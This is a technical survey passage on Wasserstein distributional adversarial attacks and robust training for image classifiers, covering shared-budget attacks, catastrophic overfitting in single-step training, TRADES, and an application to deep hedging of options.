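Le and colleagues built an attack that uses gradients only to find errors and leaves the division of the budget to an exact calculation.

In the first stage, the attacker looks for a nearby error for each correctly classified image. It considers the rival classes with the highest scores (three for CIFAR-10, five for CIFAR-100 and ten for ImageNet). For each rival, it repeatedly moves the image in the direction that raises the rival's score fastest relative to the true class's score. With the ℓ∞ norm, each move is a sign step on the gradient of the difference between the two scores. Huang and colleagues used the same difference in 2015 to estimate the shortest adversarial step, but from a single linear approximation. Here the attacker takes up to 16 steps of length δ/4, recomputing the gradient each time.

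When a step crosses the decision boundary, the attack tests the midpoint between the last correct input and the first error, keeps the half that contains the crossing, and repeats this eight times. The closest error across all the rivals becomes the candidate for that image.

The second stage decides how much probability to move from each image to its candidates. For a finite order p, this is a linear program with one shared limit on the average p-th power of the distance. If each image has one candidate, the program is the knapsack problem of Ho-Nguyen and Wright, with estimated distances in place of the true ones. The program also allows several candidates per image, so users can combine the results of different attacks. For a dataset of N images, an optimal solution uses at most N + 1 altered or unaltered images, so it splits the probability of at most one original image. The solution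 lies in the Wasserstein ball, so the resulting accuracy is a valid upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, even if the search found poor candidates.

The main test case was a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 by Sehwag and colleagues, with an accuracy of 84.59% on unaltered images. At δ = 8/255 and p = 2, the attack of Bai and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 46.71%, close to the 46.58% they had reported for this network. The two-stage attack reduced it to 25.19% in about four minutes on one GPU.

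Le and colleagues also ran the second stage on candidates from other attacks, which separates the effect of the search from the effect of dividing the budget.

| Source of the candidates | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = ∞ | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search of Le and colleagues | 12.89% | 25.19% | 58.54% | 4 |
| Attack of Bai and colleagues | 18.39% | 31.42% | 62.28% | 5 |
| Minimum-margin attack | 17.31% | 32.74% | 56.01% | 2 |
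| AutoAttack | 18.93% | 34.96% | 55.54% | 104 |

With candidates from the attack of Bai and colleagues, accuracy at p = 2 fell from 46.71% to 31.42%, which accounts for most of the improvement. Part of this drop comes from a richer set of candidates, because Le and colleagues also ran that attack with four times the budget and used bisection to move its errors closer to the originals. Across the attacks and datasets they tried, bisection lowered average accuracy by 3 to 20 points for p = 1 and p = 2.

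AutoAttack is the strongest of the four for p = ∞ and the weakest for p = 2. A pointwise attacker only needs to find an error within δ, whether at 0.1δ or at the edge. When images share a budget, finding a closer error for one image leaves more for the others. The new search is 3 points worse than AutoAttack at p = ∞, so it misses some errors within 8/255. A better search might therefore lower the p = 2 accuracy further.

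The results were similar on other networks. These are average accuracies for p = 2, with a budget of 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Networks | Attack of Bai and colleagues | Same attack as a source of candidates | Search of Le and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 45.6% | 33.6% | 29.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 23.2% | 14.2% | 9.1% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 35.1% | 25.1% | 17.7% |

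At p = 2, the new search reduced accuracy at least as much as every other attack in the comparison on all 18 networks. At p = 1, it was not always the best. On two small networks, one for CIFAR-100 and one for ImageNet, candidates from the attack of Bai and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero, while the new search left it at 2.03% and 1.30%. This is probably because the search stays within 4δ of each original input, while a p = 1 attacker can often move a few inputs further without exceeding the shared budget.

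For the ResNet-18 at 8/255, the lowest accuracy these attacks reached was 55.54% for p = ∞ and 25.19% for p = 2, a difference of 30 points. With the earlier p = 2 attack, the difference was only 9 points. Both accuracies are upper bounds, so the true gap between the two threat models could be larger or smaller. Two features of the set-up give the attacker more power than ordinary limits would allow. Some images may move by up to 32/255, an eighth of the pixel range, which a viewer could notice. The search as printed also has no step that keeps pixels between 0 and 1, and the theory allows any real values, so an attacker restricted to valid images might do slightly worse.

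### An entropic attack for p = 1

The first-order expansion can fail at p = 1, so an attack for that order needs a different method. Bertolace et al. (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks using Partial Sinkhorn Optimization*, work directly with the transport plan. Their attacker has a label-preserving 1-Wasserstein budget and chooses both the altered inputs and how much probability each receives.

This problem is not convex, because a network's loss is not concave in its input. Bertolace et al. add an entropy term, which favours plans that spread probability over many destinations, and write the objective as a difference of two convex functions. Their algorithm, Partial Sinkhorn, repeatedly replaces one of these functions with a linear approximation and then updates the plan by rescaling. The updates resemble those of Sinkhorn's algorithm, a standard method for transport problems with an entropy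 term. Sinkhorn's algorithm alternately rescales the rows and columns of a table until both have the required sums. In the attacker's problem, only the sums for the original data are fixed, because the attacker chooses the altered distribution.

They proved that whenever a subsequence of the iterates converges, its limit is a stationary point of the penalised problem. A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum but need not be the worst case. In tests on synthetic data and MNIST, the method produced stronger attacks than FGSM at comparable budgets, especially at small budgets. FGSM is a weak baseline here because it takes one step and gives every image the same budget. A comparison with the two-stage attack at p = 1 would be more informative.

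*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, by Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, also uses Sinkhorn's algorithm. Its attack moves brightness between pixels, and each image has its own budget.

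## Training against the first-order worst case

Distributionally robust training looks for the parameters θ that minimise V(δ). The expansion V(δ) = V(0) + δΥ + o(δ) suggests two ways to do this without solving the attacker's problem exactly. One is to add a penalty on the input gradients to the ordinary loss:

min over θ of E_P[J_θ(x, y)] + δΥ(θ).

The other is to move each input by the first-order map and train on the result:

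min over θ of E_P[J_θ(x̂, y)], where x̂ = x + δ h(∇J) (‖∇J‖∗/Υ)^(q−1).

In FGSM's case, the penalty is δ times the average of ‖∇J‖₁, and x̂ is x + δ sgn(∇J).

### The penalty and the moved inputs compared

Both objectives lie within o(δ) of V(δ), as the direct proof for FGSM showed. But training uses the objective's gradient with respect to θ, and two functions with similar values can have different gradients.

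The slopes agree here as well. Let s = sgn(∇J) at an input x, and let B be the matrix of mixed derivatives, whose entry B_ki is the derivative of ∂J/∂x_i with respect to the parameter θ_k. Suppose that the loss is twice continuously differentiable and that no coordinate of ∇J is zero. A small change in θ then leaves s unchanged, so the slope of the penalised loss is

∇_θ(J + δ‖∇J‖₁) = ∇_θJ(x) + δBs,

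and the slope of the loss at the moved input is

∇_θJ(x + δs) = ∇_θJ(x) + δBs + o(δ).

To first order, a training step on FGSM inputs is therefore a step on the penalised loss. We can also treat J(x + δs) − J(x) as a finite-difference estimate of the penalty δ‖∇J‖₁.

The penalised loss and the loss at the moved input agree less closely as δ grows. In the earlier logistic example with w = (2, −1), they were 0.475 and 0.693 respectively at δ = 0.5.

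Moving the inputs takes less compute than using the penalty. It needs one backward pass to find the sign step and another to update the weights, so one epoch takes as much compute as two epochs of ordinary training, as Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) point out in *Fast is better than free*. The penalty already contains a gradient, so differentiating it with respect to θ requires backpropagating through a backpropagation.

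In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) report that training on CIFAR-10 took 33 minutes with FGSM inputs and 116 minutes with projected gradient descent (PGD) inputs. GradAlign, which adds a different gradient penalty to single-step training, took 94 minutes, so it lost most of the time saved by taking a single step.

### How the best parameters shift

The penalty also predicts how robust training changes the parameters. Let θ₀ minimise the ordinary loss, and let A be the matrix of second derivatives of that loss in θ at θ₀. For a small change Δ in the parameters, the penalised loss is approximately

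V(0) + ½ΔᵀAΔ + δ(Υ + Δ·∇_θΥ),

which is smallest at Δ = −δA⁻¹∇_θΥ. Differentiating Υ gives the formula of Bartl and colleagues for the best parameters θ_δ at radius δ:

(θ_δ − θ₀)/δ → −A⁻¹ E_P[ B h(∇J) (‖∇J‖∗/Υ)^(q−1) ].

B multiplies the first-order attack on x per unit of budget. The attack changes the gradient of the average loss with respect to θ, and A⁻¹ converts this change into a shift of the minimum.

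Bartl and colleagues prove the formula for 1 < p < ∞. Among other conditions, they require a twice continuously differentiable loss, an invertible A and best parameters that converge to θ₀ as δ shrinks. ReLU networks don't meet these conditions. If you double the weights and bias that feed a ReLU unit and halve the weights that leave it, the network's output stays the same, so the best parameters are never isolated and A can't be invertible.

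The formula does work for linear regression. With p = 2 and the ℓ∞ ground norm, minimising the exact worst-case value (√E_P[e²] + δ‖w‖₁)², where e = y − w·x, is the same as minimising √E_P[e²] + δ‖w‖₁, which is the square-root lasso. Let w₀ be the least-squares solution, V(0) its mean squared error, and D = E_P[xxᵀ]. Then

E_P[e²] = V(0) + (w − w₀)ᵀD(w − w₀).

Expanding the square root to second order in w − w₀ and setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

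w_δ ≈ w₀ − δ√V(0) D⁻¹ sgn(w₀).

As in FGSM, the signs come from the input gradient, −2ew, which has the signs of the coefficients, all reversed when e is positive.

For example, let D be the identity matrix, V(0) = 1, w₀ = (1.5, −0.3) and δ = 0.1. The coefficients become (1.4, −0.2), each 0.1 closer to zero. With the ℓ2 ground norm, they shrink in proportion, to about (1.40, −0.28). In a simulation with 2,000 observations and ten coefficients, Bartl and colleagues found that the approximation closely matched the exact solution.

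They describe the lasso's effect as a shift towards zero, but a coefficient can move away from zero when the inputs are correlated. Suppose D has rows (4, 1.5) and (1.5, 1), and both coefficients are positive. Then D⁻¹ sgn(w₀) is about (−0.29, 1.43), so the first coefficient grows and the second shrinks, though the sum of their absolute values still falls.

The result is similar for p = ∞, the case that corresponds to FGSM. If the errors are symmetric about zero and independent of the inputs, the same calculation gives the mean absolute error in place of √V(0). For normally distributed errors, the mean absolute error is about 0.8√V(0), so the coefficients shift about 20% less than for p = 2.

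The shift has a cost on unseen data. Bartl and colleagues consider a sample of size N with δ = 1/√N, which makes the robust shift comparable to the sampling error in the parameters. The excess loss on the source distribution is then approximately

(1/2N)(G − Θ)ᵀA⁻¹(G − Θ),

where G is a normal random vector with mean zero that represents the sampling error, and Θ is a fixed vector that represents the robust shift. Because G averages to zero, the shift adds ΘᵀA⁻¹Θ/(2N) to the expected excess loss and takes nothing away. At this order, robust training can't improve the ordinary loss on new data from the same distribution. Any benefit must come from altered data, from a smaller δ, or from samples too small for the approximation.

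### Why single-step training can collapse

Training on FGSM inputs lowers the loss at one point, x + δs. The objective does not constrain the loss between x and that point.

Suppose the loss near a one-pixel input at 0 is J(u) = 0.1 + 400u(0.1 − u), with δ = 0.1. The gradient at 0 is 40, so FGSM takes the full step to u = 0.1, where the loss is still 0.1, and the model appears robust during training. But the loss at u = 0.05 is 1.1, above log 2, so a two-class model misclassifies that input, and an attacker who takes small steps will find it.

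The penalty would have revealed the problem, since δ|J′(0)| = 4. The two training methods give opposite results here because the curvature is so large. The penalty can also miss problems, because a network trained with it can have a loss that is flat at the training inputs but rises steeply a little further away, within reach of a sign step.

Single-step training fails in this way in practice. Wong and colleagues called the failure catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to near zero while the network remains robust to FGSM. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with δ = 8/255 and attacked it with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts.

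| Starting point | Step size | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image itself | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Perturbation from the previous batch | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random point within δ | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random point within δ | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random point within δ | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Wong and colleagues attributed the two failures to a lack of variety in the training perturbations. A sign step from the original image changes each pixel by exactly δ or not at all. A step of 2δ from a random point, clipped to the budget, also changes every pixel by δ. With a random start and a step of δ, about half the pixels change by less than δ and the average change is 0.75δ, so the network trains on points inside the box as well as its corners.

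Stopping the failed runs before the collapse partly rescued them, giving PGD accuracies of 38.86% and 40.38%. Training against seven-step PGD with the same time-saving techniques reached 50.69% but took 69 minutes, compared with about 12 minutes for the single-step runs.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), found that networks can still collapse when trained with a random start or with "free" adversarial training, which reuses each gradient to update both the weights and the perturbation. They also found that early stopping produces worse networks.

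Their remedy, GradAlign, penalises differences in direction between the input gradients at nearby points. This pushes the network towards the case where the sign step is the best attack, as it is for logistic regression. GradAlign prevented the collapse, but it requires the double backpropagation already described.

### The collapse in work from 2025 and 2026

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) took a network that had collapsed during training at 8/255 and attacked it with sign steps of different sizes. It withstood steps of 6/255 but failed badly at 2/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, after the usual symbol for the budget. The pattern matches the toy loss above, which has a bump between the image and the point used in training.

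Their method adjusts the length of the sign step to the curvature. Along the direction s, a quadratic approximation of the loss is

J(x + αs) ≈ J(x) + α‖g‖₁ + ½α² sᵀHs,

where g is the input gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives in the input. If the curvature sᵀHs is negative, the best step length is ‖g‖₁/(−sᵀHs). The gradient g′ measured after a trial step of length α satisfies s·g′ ≈ ‖g‖₁ + α sᵀHs, and substituting for the curvature gives

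α* = α/(1 − s·g′/‖g‖₁).

In the earlier overshoot example, J(u) = u − 20u², the gradient is 1 at the start and −3 after a full step of 0.1. The formula gives a step of 0.1/4 = 0.025, which maximises J.

Computing g′ takes almost no extra computation, because the backward pass used to update the weights only has to go one layer further, to the input. Teymourian and colleagues set the next step length from a running average over earlier batches, then draw each pixel's step at random between zero and that length.

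The adjustment matters more on some datasets than others. On CIFAR-10, the method used its maximum step for nearly all of training. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, it changed the step continually, and removing the adjustment cut accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%. Under AutoAttack, plain FGSM training ended with 0.42% accuracy on PathMNIST and 0.00% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, while the new method reached 35.54% and 18.56%.

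*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) proposes another single-step method, which changes the ground norm by replacing the sign step with an ℓ_r step whose exponent adapts to the gradient. The method avoided the collapse at 8/255 without random noise and used 1.02 times as much computation as FGSM training. With a noisy start and a loss term that encourages consistent outputs, it reached 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

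Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the weights through a collapse. In plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. Across checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80% while PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to zero, so the single FGSM step no longer approximated the PGD direction.

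The training loss barely reflected the collapse. Pan kept a running average of the weights, which remained robust throughout, and measured the loss along the straight line from this average to the collapsed weights. The loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level, while PGD accuracy lost 69 to 77% of its starting value. The loss therefore did little to steer gradient descent back towards robust weights.

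Pan proposes resetting the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best. Combined with a training loss that penalises differences between the outputs on original and altered images, this gave 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with no collapse in four runs. Without resets, half of the runs collapsed.

The evidence for the reset itself is limited, because only one of the four guarded runs triggered it. With a threshold of ten points, that run reset one epoch later and finished at 7.94% accuracy. The reset also can't save plain FGSM training, because the running average eventually drifts there too.

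These studies describe the collapse better than they explain what starts it. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share, but this loss could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause.

Pan and Yao benchmarked the remedies under one protocol, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and averaging the results over three runs.

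| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Minutes of training |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 33 |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.09% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 94 |
| LIET | 49.99% | 43 |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 49 |
| PGD | 44.33% | 116 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 117 |

LIET and NuAT are both single-step methods. LIET removes label information from the attack, and NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on original and altered images. Plain FGSM's robust accuracy is above zero because Pan and Yao keep the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy on held-out images, which usually comes from before any collapse.

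They conclude that single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. But the single-step methods also use averaged weights, so the fair comparison is with PGD with averaged weights, in the last row. The best single-step method scores 0.4 points lower than that, in less than half the time. A method that does well on one dataset can also do poorly on another. On CIFAR-100, NuAT reached only 14.41%, compared with 26.90% for PGD with averaged weights.

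### TRADES as a Wasserstein problem

Many training methods compare the network's outputs on the original and altered images, as NuAT does. The worst-case value V(δ) does not cover them, because its loss J(x, y) takes only one image. Bui and colleagues (2022) proposed a more general problem that does. In the form given by *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks*, it is

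min over θ of sup over π of E_π[J_θ(x, x′, y)],

where π is a coupling that moves each x to some x′ with the same label, and the p-average of the distances is at most δ. The attacker now chooses the coupling itself, since the loss depends on which original each altered image came from.

Let f(x) be the network's output and L the cross-entropy loss. Setting J = L(f(x′), y) and p = ∞ gives the saddle-point problem of Madry and colleagues. Setting

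J = L(f(x), y) + βL(f(x), f(x′))

and p = ∞ gives TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its first term rewards accuracy on unaltered images, its second rewards outputs that change little under attack, and β sets the balance. MART, a method that gives special treatment to misclassified images, also fits the framework.

The first-order expansion still applies, with Υ computed from the gradient of J in x′ at x′ = x. For TRADES, however, this gradient is zero. If α_k(x) is the probability of class k, the second term of the loss is −β Σ α_k(x) log α_k(x′). Its gradient in x′ at x′ = x is −β Σ ∇α_k(x), which vanishes because the probabilities always add up to 1. So Υ = 0, and the first-order map gives no direction. For a smooth network, the damage grows like δ² instead of δ, and a gradient attack has to start a little way from x to get a nonzero gradient.

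### Fine-tuning against the shared-budget attack

After their attack paper, Bai and colleagues studied training in *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks*, where they replace the p = ∞ attacker in TRADES with a p = 2 attacker. The attack takes 20 steps and uses ReDLR, the loss that ignores misclassified images. ReDLR also avoids the vanishing gradient, because its slope is non-zero on correctly classified images. The weight updates use cross-entropy instead, because ReDLR is flat on misclassified images, which the network needs to learn from.

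Training proceeds in batches, which does not suit an attack with a shared budget. The solution is to estimate Υ from a random tenth of the data before each update and to give batch b the budget

δ_b = δΥ_b/Υ,

where Υ_b is the sensitivity of that batch. For batches of equal size, the average of Υ_b² is Υ², so the average of δ_b² is δ² and the batches together spend exactly the full budget. In the toy dataset with δ = 0.1 and one image per batch, the three gets 0.14 and the seven gets 0.02, as in the full attack. Giving each batch a budget of δ would have moved both by 0.1, which is FGSM.

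With longer attacks, the batch version is weaker than the full one. It reduced the original TRADES network's accuracy to 63.99%, compared with 57.56% for the full p = 2 attack and 70.61% for the pointwise attack. This is about half of the full attack's advantage over the pointwise attack.

Training from scratch would have taken a lot of computation, so the study fine-tuned five networks from RobustBench for at most 20 epochs on the original CIFAR-10 images. It first added a little noise to all the weights or reset the last layer. The table gives accuracies before and after fine-tuning, with δ = 8/255.

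| Network | Extra data in original training | Unaltered images | p = ∞ attack | p = 2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (2019), TRADES | none | 84.92 → 83.71% | 57.05 → 59.99% | 42.99 → 50.53% |
| Chen and Lee (2024) | none | 86.54 → 85.44% | 60.14 → 62.12% | 43.76 → 53.42% |
| Gowal and colleagues (2020) | extra photographs | 89.48 → 85.93% | 66.44 → 63.39% | 50.99 → 52.14% |
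| Cui and colleagues (2023) | 20 million synthetic images | 92.16 → 88.88% | 70.92 → 68.71% | 53.16 → 58.02% |
| Wang and colleagues (2023) | 20 million synthetic images | 92.44 → 91.45% | 70.62 → 69.19% | 52.14 → 55.93% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy under the p = 2 attack for all five networks, by 1.15 to 9.66 percentage points. It raised pointwise accuracy for the two networks trained only on CIFAR-10 but lowered it for the other three, which had been trained on extra data. Accuracy on unaltered images fell for all five. The paper's claim that fine-tuning maintains pointwise robustness therefore overstates the results for the three networks trained on extra data. A likely reason these networks lost accuracy is that fine-tuning used only the 50,000 original images, with 10,000 of those set aside for validation.

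The p = 2 gains may overstate the improvement. The test attack was a 20-step attack with ReDLR, almost the same as the one used in fine-tuning, and the collapse of FGSM training shows that a network can learn to resist its training attack and little else. The two-stage attack of Le and colleagues would be a better test, since it reduced accuracy much further on the networks they tried. The table also shows the best of eight configurations for each network, which can inflate the gains and matters most for the smallest one. The study did not fine-tune the same networks against a pointwise attacker for 20 epochs, so some of the improvement may come from the additional training rather than from p = 2.

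### Hedging options

The same training method can be used in finance, where it matters more which distribution the data come from. A bank that has sold an option can reduce its risk by trading the underlying share. Deep hedging trains a neural network to decide how many shares to hold at each date, given the prices so far. The training data are usually price paths simulated from a model, and real prices may not follow that model.

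*Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (He, Sutter and Gonon, 2025) treats each price path as an input, with dates in place of pixels. The distance between two paths is the largest price difference on any date, so the ground norm is ℓ∞. The first-order attack therefore shifts a path's price by the same amount on every date, up or down. The training loss is the loss on the attacked paths plus a multiple of the loss on the original ones.

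Their main experiments use the Heston model, in which volatility varies randomly along with the price. The loss is the conditional value at risk of the hedging outcome, which concentrates on the worst results. Attacking the prices given to an ordinarily trained hedger raised this loss from 1.93 to 2.45 at δ = 0.1 and to 8.07 at δ = 0.5. Linear extrapolation from the loss at δ = 0.01 gives 2.29 and 3.74, so the first-order estimate is too low at larger budgets, as it was for cross-entropy on CIFAR-10.

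He and colleagues then trained hedgers on between 5,000 and 100,000 simulated paths and tested them on a million new ones from the same model. With 5,000 paths, training against attacks on both price and variance gave an average loss of 2.86, compared with 6.21 for ordinary training. The worst hedger had a loss of 3.60 with adversarial training and 10.62 with ordinary training. With more data the gap nearly closed, and both average losses were about 1.95. The pattern was similar when they varied the model's parameters by up to 10% in the test data.

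Adversarial training probably improves the result at 5,000 paths by acting as a regulariser, since the ordinary hedger's loss of 6.21 is a sign of severe overfitting. The calculation that a robust shift can't help on new data from the same distribution doesn't apply here, because it assumes enough data for the sampling error in the parameters to be small. A simpler regulariser, such as a penalty on large weights, might do as well, but the test on simulated paths compares adversarial training only with ordinary training.

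To test on real prices, He and colleagues simulated training paths for five large American companies. For one training set, they used fixed model parameters estimated from the 250 days before 8 March 2020. For the other, they drew parameters at random from the range of estimates since 2008, a robust method Lütkebohmert and colleagues proposed in 2022. They scaled simulated and real paths to start at 10. The table shows the profit or loss on each company's actual prices from 9 March 2020.

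| Training | Apple | Amazon | Berkshire Hathaway | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed parameters, ordinary | −2.261 | −0.981 | −2.086 | −1.275 | −4.341 |
| Fixed parameters, adversarial | −0.579 | −0.291 | −0.127 | −0.459 | −0.564 |
| Random parameters, ordinary | −0.830 | −0.849 | −0.281 | 0.026 | −0.223 |
| Random parameters, adversarial | −0.739 | −0.860 | −0.294 | 0.199 | −0.144 |

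Adversarial training reduced the loss for all five companies when the parameters were fixed. With random parameters, it reduced the loss for three but slightly increased it for Amazon and Berkshire Hathaway, so most of its benefit disappeared once the training data covered a range of market conditions. Each figure comes from a single price path, and all five paths start in the same market crash, so the table provides little more than one observation of how the methods behave under stress.
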